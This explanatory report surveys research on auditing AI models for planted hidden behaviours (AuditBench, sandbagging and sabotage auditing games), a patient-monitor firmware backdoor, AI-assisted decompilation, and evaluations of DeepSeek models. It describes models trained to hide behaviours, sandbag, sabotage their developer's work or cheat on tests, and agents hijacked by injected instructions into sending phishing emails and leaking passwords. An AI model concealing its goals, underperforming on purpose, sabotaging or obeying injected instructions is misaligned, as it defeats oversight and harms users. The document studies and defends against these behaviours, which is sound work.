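Four teams investigated the original model, and three succeeded. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but that methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover the objective.

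### What query access leaves out

A team with only query access can see the model's answers but not its activations or training data. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic gave the same model to an AI agent that could chat with it, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning the game.

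Searching the data would help because it could lead an auditor straight to the documents about the biases. Activations can show that seemingly unrelated habits are connected. In the rebuilt model, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active when the model gave populations, added needless decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. The same feature was active on the documents describing the biases.

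However, the researchers already knew the answer when they found this feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor. In the unmodified model, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, only some of which concern machine learning.

An auditor with query access can still use some indirect methods, such as getting the model to write the user's next message or to continue a passage that describes "the assistant" in the third person. On the original model, the first method revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. But both require control over the raw text that goes into the model, which ordinary chat services don't offer. They also failed almost completely on the rebuilt model once its makers had trained it to resist questioning.

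Anthropic's agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop it.

### Fifty-six models and ten guesses

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh every time. Sheshadri and colleagues took advantage of this in AuditBench, a set of 56 models for comparing auditing tools. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others depend on the context. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

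The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which researchers had observed the behaviour.

Many of the models then admitted to their behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. The milder version of this secrecy training used only example answers without an admission, while the stricter version also penalised answers that contained one. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training produced 56 models.

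The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The team tested 13 sets of tools and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set, which comes to 896 runs per set. The agent could always chat with the model, and most sets added one more tool:

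| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user messages or text completion, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| User messages in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model continue. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In the batch versions, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent received all the responses. Petri is an automated auditor that puts a model through prepared scenarios.

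The agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right, so 58.0% is a generous figure. A company that commissioned such an audit would have to check all ten. Small differences between tools mean little, because all 896 runs covered the same 14 behaviours, and one or two behaviours could account for the difference.

Tools that use the model's internals had mixed results. The team tested sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, a method that reads provisional next words from a middle layer, and "activation oracles", which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, these five tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On example-trained models with the same training, the rate was about 34% with or without them. After the stricter training, the rate was three to four percentage points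 lower with these tools than with chat alone.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped a lot with one document-trained model that was hostile to AI regulation. The agent identified this hostility in one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight of 16 with the autoencoder, because features about regulation and governance prompted it to ask about AI policy. But batches of text completions worked in 15 of 16 runs on the same model, without any access to its internals.

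These results seem to conflict with those of the 2025 game, where interpretability was useful. One possible reason is that the AuditBench autoencoder covered only 50 general prompts, which might not activate a behaviour that depends on context. The AuditBench tools also did not search the training data.

### Why documents give more away than examples

Every group of models had the same 14 behaviours, but the success rate varied with how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for document-trained models with milder secrecy training and 22.2% for example-trained models with stricter secrecy training.

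This is probably because the documents describe the behaviour in words. A model trained on them can reproduce parts of them when an auditor asks it to continue some text, much as Microsoft's scanner gets models to repeat their fine-tuning data. Example conversations show the behaviour without describing it, so an auditor has to create a situation that triggers it, notice what the model does and work out the pattern.

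The results for text completion in batches fit this explanation. The method succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder secrecy training and 82.6% on those with the stricter kind. Since the average over all 56 models was 58.0%, the rate for example-trained models must have been only about 31%. The secrecy training consisted of conversations, which may be why it did little to stop document-trained models from revealing their planted behaviours in ordinary text.

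Document-trained models were also more likely to admit to their behaviour in conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in a summary of their work that, before any secrecy training, these models did so on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for example-trained models. A supplier who wanted to hide a behaviour would therefore do better to train it into the model with examples.

### Evidence that the agent did not use

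Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether their output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent, a problem the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion one prompt at a time, the agent never tried it. It succeeded in only about 15% of runs with this single-prompt version, even on the document-trained behaviours that batches of completions reliably revealed. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

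Other tools distracted the agent. With Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of these runs it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped with a model that defers too much to users, which the agent identified in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But the agent identified a model's concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs instead of 60. Steering models towards honesty was worse, because it made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

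Evidence helps an auditing agent only if it leads the agent to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder produced features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of looking for this kind of cheating. Checking whether evidence fits a suspected behaviour is easier than thinking of the behaviour. The team expects that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

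### Harmless models among the suspects

Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a clean model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute that included clean models. The auditors received five models and had to decide which were sandbagging, or hiding their true abilities during tests. Two were sandbagging and three were harmless, but the red team had given two of the harmless models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

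The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and were willing to approve only one model, which was sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. A model that suddenly improves after seeing one correct answer may have been hiding its ability, and this clue helped them classify two of the five correctly, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

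Auditors did much better in Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Within two hours, a researcher had read its reports and some of the most suspicious transcripts and classified all five models correctly.

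The automated auditor's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence got lost when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of bad behaviour. The harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

The outcomes probably differed mainly because the UK red team tried to fool its auditors, while Anthropic's saboteurs were not hiding. Each game had only five models, too few to give a reliable error rate.

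### Searching without a list of parts

The chip experiment by Puschner and colleagues, in which inspectors found 37 of 40 changes, has the same basic design as these games. In both, researchers plant faults and keep the answers from the people searching for them. All About Circuits describes the chip inspectors as not knowing what to look for or where, which is true of the specific changes. But the inspectors had a layout and a label for every cell, so they could check whether each of the 3.4 million cells was the type given in the file. Any mismatch counted, including one that nobody had anticipated.

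Nobody can give a model's auditor a complete list of behaviours to check, so the auditor first has to guess what kind of fault to look for. Lamerton and Roger tested five black-box methods on models with a hidden loyalty to one politician, and none detected it unless the auditor knew who the politician was. Even when the auditor knew, no method succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on any model.

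It is also harder to check an auditor's answer for a language model than for a chip. A cell's type can be checked against the design file, but in AuditBench a language model has to decide whether a guess is close enough to the planted behaviour. One model is increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditing agent interpreted it as sycophancy and missed the behaviour. A developer might still have found that answer useful.

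The results of both kinds of test depend on which faults the researchers plant. Puschner and colleagues made their changes at random positions, and Dorschel and colleagues argue that a few such changes may not cover the full range of difficulty. To show what a careful attacker could do, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, a small processor core, that gives a program privileges it shouldn't have. It relies on swapping cells that look the same from the back of the chip, so images like those in the original experiment would not reveal it.

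In AuditBench, the same behaviour could be easy or hard to find depending on how the team had trained the model. A success rate measured on planted faults therefore depends partly on how well someone hid them. A real attacker would try to choose the faults that are hardest to find, whether in a chip or in a model.

### Planted and accidental behaviours

Researchers call models with planted behaviours "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. They plant behaviours because, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out, when bad behaviour arises naturally, the right answer is often unknown and other influences are hard to control.

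It is unclear whether planted behaviours are easier or harder to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect theirs are easier, because Minder and colleagues found readable traces after narrow fine-tuning, and accidental behaviours may be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be harder, because a model trained directly on a behaviour doesn't need to reason about it in writing, where an auditor could read it.

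*How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that interpretability results on planted models depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. It proposes checking that a model organism's activations look natural before relying on it. Another approach is to make the behaviour develop as it might in practice. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that if the training roughly matches what happens in practice, the model's internal representations should roughly match too. The 2025 game was partly realistic in this way, since real models exploit flaws in reward models, but its biases were invented and came from synthetic documents.

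These doubts matter more to a developer checking its own model for unintended faults than to someone who suspects a supplier of dishonesty, because a dishonest supplier would also plant the behaviour on purpose and could use the same training methods.

One of Anthropic's automated auditors found seven of ten planted behaviours in tests. It also found unplanned behaviours in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". A person had to read many transcripts to pick out the real problems.

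The AuditBench team found an accidental fault in their own models when they had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for anything strange other than the planted behaviours. In about a fifth of the transcripts, the audited model had finished its answer and then invented a reply from the user. Nearly all of these came from models with the stricter secrecy training. The cause was a bug in that training data, where on average 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

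This fault was common and easy to recognise once someone looked for it. The scan also flagged other oddities, but the team reproduced them in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 further samples. The researchers think these may have been chance errors but had no answer key to check this against.

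## Firmware analysis of a patient monitor that contacted an unknown address

It can also be hard to tell whether an odd function in a device's firmware is deliberate or a mistake. In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported a backdoor in the Contec CMS8000, a monitor for patients' vital signs. Contec, a Chinese company, sells to hospitals and clinics in the United States and Europe. Researchers at two security companies then examined the code and largely agreed with CISA about what it did, but concluded that it was there because of bad design.

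### From flash chip to readable code

The analyst first needs a copy of the firmware. Some manufacturers let anyone download it. Otherwise, the analyst can capture an update as it is sent to the device, copy the firmware through a debugging port, or read it from the memory chip. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* describes the last method. The company's researchers bought a monitor, unsoldered its flash memory chip and put the chip in a reader.

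This produces one long string of bytes, called an image. The analyst unpacks it into separate files using software that looks for byte patterns marking the start of known formats. Claroty's image used a common file system for flash memory and contained a version of Linux. If the manufacturer has encrypted the image or invented its own format, the analyst may be unable to unpack it.

The next step is to identify the components, many of which are usually open-source programs with known flaws. In *Healthcare Monitors at Risk Beyond a Backdoor*, Davila Loranca used an automated tool that identified the monitor's kernel as Linux 2.4.20, which dates from 2002. The tool also listed many known flaws that might affect it, but someone would have to check them on the device to confirm that they do.

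The analyst then examines the manufacturer's own code. A disassembler translates the bytes into the processor's instructions, and a decompiler reconstructs an approximation of the original source code, without the programmers' comments or most of their variable and function names. On the CMS8000, a single program called "monitor" performs most of the device's functions, from reading the sensors to installing updates.

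Text stored in a program usually stays readable. Davila Loranca of Palo Alto Networks took commands from a screenshot CISA had published and searched for them in VirusTotal, a huge collection of files that people have submitted for virus scanning. One file matched, and a second search listed every network address in it. An auditor can't search a neural network's weights for an address this way.

Analysts also run the firmware in an emulator, software that imitates the device's processor on an ordinary computer, so that they can pause the program and examine its memory. But firmware often crashes without the device's own sensors, buttons and saved settings. Analysts can instead run the real device on an isolated network and record everything it sends, although this reveals only what the device does during the test.

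### Failures across thousands of images

In 2016, Chen, Egele and colleagues published *Towards Automated Dynamic Analysis for Linux-based Embedded Firmware*, a study of 23,035 firmware images from 42 manufacturers. Their system automatically tried to unpack each image, run it in an emulator and attack it over a simulated network.

The system unpacked 9,486 of the images and failed on the other 59%. The team tried 74 attacks and found that 887 images were vulnerable to at least one. The true number was probably higher, because many of the unpacked images never ran well enough to test. Fourteen of the flaws were previously unknown. Some of these let an outsider run commands on the device or read its passwords, and others let an overlong input overwrite part of its memory.

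Emulation has improved since then. In 2020, Kim and colleagues tested a system called FirmAE on 1,124 firmware images from routers and cameras. It ran 79% of them, compared with 16% for the 2016 system, mainly by working around common causes of failure instead of imitating each device exactly.

These systems look for known types of mistake, so they could easily miss a backdoor that works as its maker intended. If the inspector can't unpack a firmware image, they learn nothing about whether the device is safe.

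### What CISA found in the monitor

CISA came across the function while checking something else. An outside researcher had reported a different flaw in the monitor and passed on a recording of strange network traffic. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes how the agency's team examined three versions of the firmware and found the same function in all of them. It works as follows:

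1. The monitor switches on its network connection, even if the connection was off.
2. It opens a shared folder on a computer at a fixed address.
3. It checks whether the folder contains a file named "monitor".
4. If so, it copies everything in the folder over its own programs.
5. It copies some of the new files to other places on the device and closes the folder.

Whoever controls the computer at that address can therefore replace the monitor's software. Public records linked the address to a university, not to Contec or a hospital. The function doesn't check where the files came from or record which ones it has replaced, so a hospital would not know what software its monitor was running. Because of these features, CISA thought the function was very unlikely to be an alternative way of installing updates.

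The monitor also sent patient data to the same address. To test this, CISA's team built a simulated network with a computer at that address, invented a patient and attached sensors to the monitor. The monitor connected as soon as it started up and began sending the patient's details and readings. It used port 515, which is normally reserved for printers, instead of the usual protocol for medical data. On the real internet, the team saw the monitor try to connect to the university's address but never saw a reply.

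Contec sent CISA two patched firmware versions in November and December 2024. The second no longer switched on the network connection at start-up, but this did not disable the suspicious function, which itself switches on the connection.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) on the same day as CISA's report. The agency advised anyone who relied on remote monitoring to unplug the device and stop using it. Others could keep using it at the bedside with the network cable out and the wireless off, but should stop if they couldn't turn off the wireless. The FDA knew of no attacks, injuries or deaths connected with these flaws.

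### An address printed in the manual

Claroty published its reply on 2 February, three days after CISA's report, according to SC Media's *Backdoor in Contec CMS8000 monitors may allow faulty patient readings*. Claroty's main evidence was Contec's manual, which tells hospitals to assign this address to their central station, the computer that collects data from all the monitors. Companies that resell the monitor under other names give the same instruction.

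In a hospital that follows the manual, the monitor would send patient data to the hospital's own computer and look for updates there. Port 515 is also less suspicious in this setting, because it is one of six ports the monitor uses to communicate with the central station.

Claroty's researchers think Contec made a basic mistake in choosing the address. Some address ranges are reserved for private networks, and traffic to them does not travel over the internet, but Contec chose a public address belonging to someone else. Davila Loranca traced the range containing it to China's education and research network, and found code that gives the monitor a neighbouring address. With that setting, the monitor would normally look for the central station on its local network. Claroty warns that if a hospital uses different network settings, the monitor will look for updates on the internet.

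The researchers found no file server at the address. They could start an update by pressing a button on the monitor while it was starting up, and they believed this was the only way. CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, revised later in February, also lists choosing to update the monitor from its menu, which runs the code that CISA had found. The button starts similar code in another program. Both methods require someone to operate the monitor, but in its default configuration the monitor sends patient data without any such action whenever it is connected to a patient.

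Claroty called insecure design the most likely explanation. Davila Loranca agreed and added that the update function prints an error message if it can't open the shared folder, which would be strange in a secret backdoor. Davila Loranca also ruled out a deliberate backdoor altogether, but error messages and manuals aren't enough to prove that there wasn't one.

### Evidence of intent

As in the dispute over the ProASIC3 chip, evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. The lack of any check on the files is dangerous, but a careless engineer might leave it out just as a spy would. CISA also argued that using a numerical address gives a spy some deniability, because registering a domain name would create a record of who was behind it. But an engineer who expects the device to stay on a local network has an ordinary reason to use a number.

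Contec's record suggests carelessness. CISA's earlier advisory on the same monitor, *Contec Health CMS8000*, listed built-in passwords, leftover debugging code and poor access controls.

The manual is the best evidence against a deliberate backdoor, since a spy would have little reason to print the address there. It also weakens the claim that the function was hidden. The FDA defines a backdoor as hidden functionality that users are not told about, and Contec did tell users about the address. However, it only told hospitals which address to give their central station, and did not say that the monitor would install any files it found there.

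On the available evidence, insecure design is a much more plausible explanation than espionage, though a clever spy could have chosen an address with an innocent explanation. Traffic records from the university would help settle the matter, especially if they showed that someone there had collected patient data or sent altered software to monitors. Contec's design documents and old versions of the code might show who chose the address and why. The absence of a file server in 2025 is weaker evidence, because someone could have run one earlier or could set one up later.

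### Whether the response should depend on intent

Users had to act quickly whichever explanation was right, because an attacker could exploit the monitor without Contec's cooperation. Claroty had shown this at a conference in 2022. Its researchers impersonated the address to load their own program onto a monitor, took control of it, faked a patient's vital signs and made the device unusable, as ransomware would.

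The recommendations were therefore similar. CISA advised hospitals to take the monitors off their networks or, if they couldn't, to block the address. Claroty and Davila Loranca also recommended blocking the whole range of 256 addresses around it. Claroty also advised replacing the monitors unless Contec fixed the firmware, but described ways to keep using them if the hospital made sure their traffic could reach only its own central station.

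Intent matters more for the hospital's later decisions. Claroty argued that the apparent lack of malice should affect how hospitals prioritise the work. A hospital that suspects spying should search its old network records for signs of data theft and reconsider any other equipment from the same supplier. It also has a reason to distrust the supplier's patches. If the cause was carelessness, the hospital can expect the supplier to try to fix the problem, but someone still has to check the patches, as CISA's experience with the first two shows.

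In July 2025, the FDA announced a new patch from Contec that removes all networking from the monitor, so staff can use it only at the bedside. Hospital staff had to ask Contec for the patch and installation instructions. Unplugging the network cable and turning off the wireless has much the same effect without requiring the hospital to trust new software from Contec.

### Rebuilding source code with AI agents

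CISA and Claroty needed to understand only a small part of the monitor's software. Recovering the source code of an entire program used to take far more work, but by late 2026 AI agents had greatly reduced the effort.

*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported on the closure of decomp.dev, a website for hobbyists who reconstruct video game source code. The site's administrator, known as Encounter, wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. Now AI could speed up the work so much that it was no longer possible to tell which projects people were leading. Encounter complained that outsiders were using AI to finish other people's projects or rushing out barely working versions of games.

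Most of these projects aim for a "matching" decompilation. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains why this suits AI agents well. An agent writes source code for part of the program, compiles it with the original compiler and settings, and compares the result with the original byte by byte. If they differ, the agent changes the code and tries again. It can do this for hours without anyone judging its work.

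A match is also very strong evidence that the code is right. If the whole compiled program is identical to the original, it will do the same thing for every input, including a trigger that nobody has tested. By contrast, the program that Klix and colleagues recovered from the Maggie chip only matched the chip's behaviour on recorded inputs. Someone still has to read and understand the matching source code, because any backdoor in the original program will also be in the reconstruction, perhaps under a harmless-sounding name that the agent made up.

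*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes what can happen without an automatic check. Heumann and several others spent three months using AI agents to decompile a first-person shooter. In the first month, three agents wrote code while a fourth reviewed it. The agents worked through about 80% of the game, and it could start, show its menu and load maps.

The code was easy to read but wrong in many places. The agents had got some data types wrong, invented some of the logic and left out other parts they treated as unnecessary. They had also replaced simple memory lookups with a far slower method. The reviewing agent missed many of these problems because it accepted the comments the other agents had written to justify their changes and did not check the original game.

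Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic test of whether each function matched the original code of the 2009 game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2. The team also postponed its plans to modernise the game, because the plans had given the agents an excuse for departing from that code. By October, 83% of the functions matched byte for byte, according to the headline of the Tom's Hardware article *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*.

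Some other projects went dramatically fast partly because they built on earlier human work. TechSpot points out that many of them started from code that volunteers had spent five or six years reconstructing, so the agents only had to finish the reconstruction. Better decompilation tools also helped. An inspector with the firmware of an obscure medical device would have the tools but probably not the years of earlier work. The inspector might also not know which compiler the manufacturer used, which would make an exact match much harder.

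### Testing agents on programs with hidden backdoors

An exact match can confirm that an agent has recovered a program correctly, but no comparable check can confirm that it has found every backdoor. The software company Quesma directly tested whether AI agents can find backdoors, using a benchmark called BinaryAudit. According to *Introducing BinaryAudit*, the company's researchers worked with a reverse engineer who had previously found malicious code in Polish trains. They hid backdoors in open-source programs and gave agents the compiled versions and the decompiler Ghidra, but no source code.

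The benchmark has 33 tasks, and Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives results for 26 models. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when the benchmark came out in February 2026, detected backdoors 49% of the time, compared with 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. It has since fallen to second place. Quesma said in its press release that Opus 4.6 often flagged safe software as dangerous. These false alarms, like a flagged cell on a chip, are easy to check because the agent can name the suspicious function and an analyst can read it. Models released since early 2026 are much more capable, so newer agents would probably do better.

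Agents have become better at reverse engineering in general. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) introduced SRE-Bench, a set of 19 private programs averaging 16,900 lines of code. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing them from scratch, so that no model could have seen the source code in training. They then produced 262 compiled versions, using 44 techniques that make programs harder to analyse. The versions have 1,572 tasks in total. The best of five models, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed every task for 31.5% of the versions.

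A month or two later, OpenAI reported far higher scores for its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. According to *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026), the model solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI's one-attempt figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 55.9%, while Zhang's was 31.5%, so their test conditions must have differed. Even so, the rise from 55.9% to 88.0% in OpenAI's own tests is large.

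A supplier who wants to hide something can make the program harder to read, for example by scrambling its text or adding misleading code. After a customer claimed that AI had made such protection useless, the security company Quarkslab tested it by asking AI agents to recover hidden text from increasingly well-protected programs. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* concludes that the customer was not right, "but not entirely wrong either".

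## Testing open-weight models released by DeepSeek

The agents in Quesma's benchmark were looking for backdoors that someone had planted, but people who test models from the Chinese company DeepSeek don't know whether there is anything to find. DeepSeek released the weights of its best-known model, R1, in January 2025, but outsiders could not observe how the company trained it.

### The US government's evaluation

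In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of R1 and two later DeepSeek models, R1-0528 and V3.1. CAISI compared them with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI and Opus 4 from Anthropic, using 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark.

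The security tests included agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or file that an AI agent will read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model stops refusing. With the jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

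These results are good reasons not to give the models access to anything important. But they are evidence of weak defences, not of a hidden function, because in both tests the malicious instruction comes from an outsider.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. This ratio doesn't show how common the problem is, but CAISI reported rates when it tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, later that year. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. In Chinese, it was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

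### An evaluator with an interest in the result

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. In the press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's listed tasks also include ensuring American dominance of international standards. All of this could influence which tests the agency runs and which results it emphasises, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

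The angriest critic was Hartford, who makes "uncensored" models himself and wrote *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He pointed out that CAISI had reported no backdoor or spyware, that outsiders could not reproduce its private benchmarks, and that it had not tested American models for American bias. The last objection is fair, especially since Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for American superiority in Llama. Hartford was wrong to say that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because the comparison included gpt-oss.

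Private benchmarks have the advantage that developers can't train on the questions. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks its developer had chosen. On CAISI's own set, which included private tests, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Hartford also argued that a downloaded model sends no data anywhere. That is true of the weights, which are only numbers, but an agent that uses them may have access to email and the internet. The hijacked agents in CAISI's simulation sent out passwords.

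### Newer models, narrower tests

CAISI's report on V4 Pro covered only ability and cost. Its next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), returned to security and found a much more secure Chinese model. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that software had tailored to the target, though not as long as closed American models. Chinese models evidently need not be easy to hijack. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to build a working exploit when the task didn't sound malicious.

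The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was well behind the best models at hacking and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. None of these three reports includes results on political content or a search for backdoors.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* lists "the presence of backdoors" among the things evaluators can measure, and says that no Chinese model would come close to passing suitable standards. That is too confident, because researchers can measure how often a detector finds backdoors they planted themselves, but no existing test can show that a given model has no backdoors.

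Test results can depend on which copy of a model is tested. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and warned that the developer's online service might behave differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found such a gap for R1. On 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, R1's answers differed significantly from those of the comparison models, but the answers from a version hosted by Amazon did not. On American political topics, neither version stood out. Most of the comparison models were Western, and the study notes that Asian ones might have given a different result.

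### Answers that depend on the language

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports on tests in which the private company Vals AI asked models from several countries hundreds of political questions. Some Chinese models openly criticised their government. Most of the recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer, so counting refusals would miss much of the bias, which appears when a model endorses an official position.

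Most of the models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, though the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Telling a model that it was working for a company in the United States generally made its answers less favourable to China. The language result suggests an ordinary explanation for this, that models infer what kind of answer the user expects. An auditor who saw only the company result in a Chinese model might instead suspect a trigger that hides the bias from Americans.

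When Vals AI made models answer only yes or no, some results changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about what answer was expected.

### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

CrowdStrike, which sells security products, reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Users would find this harder to notice than a biased answer about Taiwan.

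CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and combined them with 121 versions of the instructions that precede a conversation. The plainest version described the model only as an assistant that generates code. Others added whom the code was for, such as a financial institution, or a political detail, such as "run by Uyghurs", neither of which was relevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike ran every combination five times, which produced 30,250 answers per model. It used the original weights of R1 so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

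Another language model rated each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person rated 85 of the answers as a check, and the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With the plain instructions, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. The company described this as an increase of almost 50%, which is a relative increase equivalent to about eight percentage points.

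R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning and then replied only that it could not help.

### How strong the evidence is

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking an especially bad example, because it gave no rate of vulnerable answers for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other settings in Tibet. The numbers support his suspicion. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, and the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a rise this large about once in 70 comparisons. Testing 120 altered versions would therefore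 produce one or two such rises on average, even if the added words had no effect. CrowdStrike says that several additions had statistically significant effects, but does not say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

The baseline is also a problem, because the Tibet example adds both Tibet and an industrial control system. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which relays an earlier Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's tests, gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems generally. If that figure comes from the same experiment, the industrial setting accounted for nearly half of the increase, and Tibet added only 4.4 percentage points, or 11 answers out of 250, which could easily be chance.

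The largest effect in that report was for the Islamic State, at 42.1%. This is unlikely to be due to chance, but many other governments are also hostile to the Islamic State. CrowdStrike published baseline rates for two Western models but not their rates with the political additions, so readers can't tell whether those models also write worse code for terrorist groups.

A study of a different model shows that the worst case can be misleading. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B descriptions of different users and checked its code with a security scanner. The scanner found 48 problems when the prompt described no particular user, and between 34 and 71 when it described one. The highest count is 48% above the neutral one, similar to CrowdStrike's headline figure, but the study found no systematic pattern.

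*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, reports that researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, could not reproduce CrowdStrike's result. They tested two of the political triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference. They also found none when they replaced the ratings with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws, or when they ran 282 tasks from an existing benchmark that checks code with conventional software. R1's general programming ability did not decline either.

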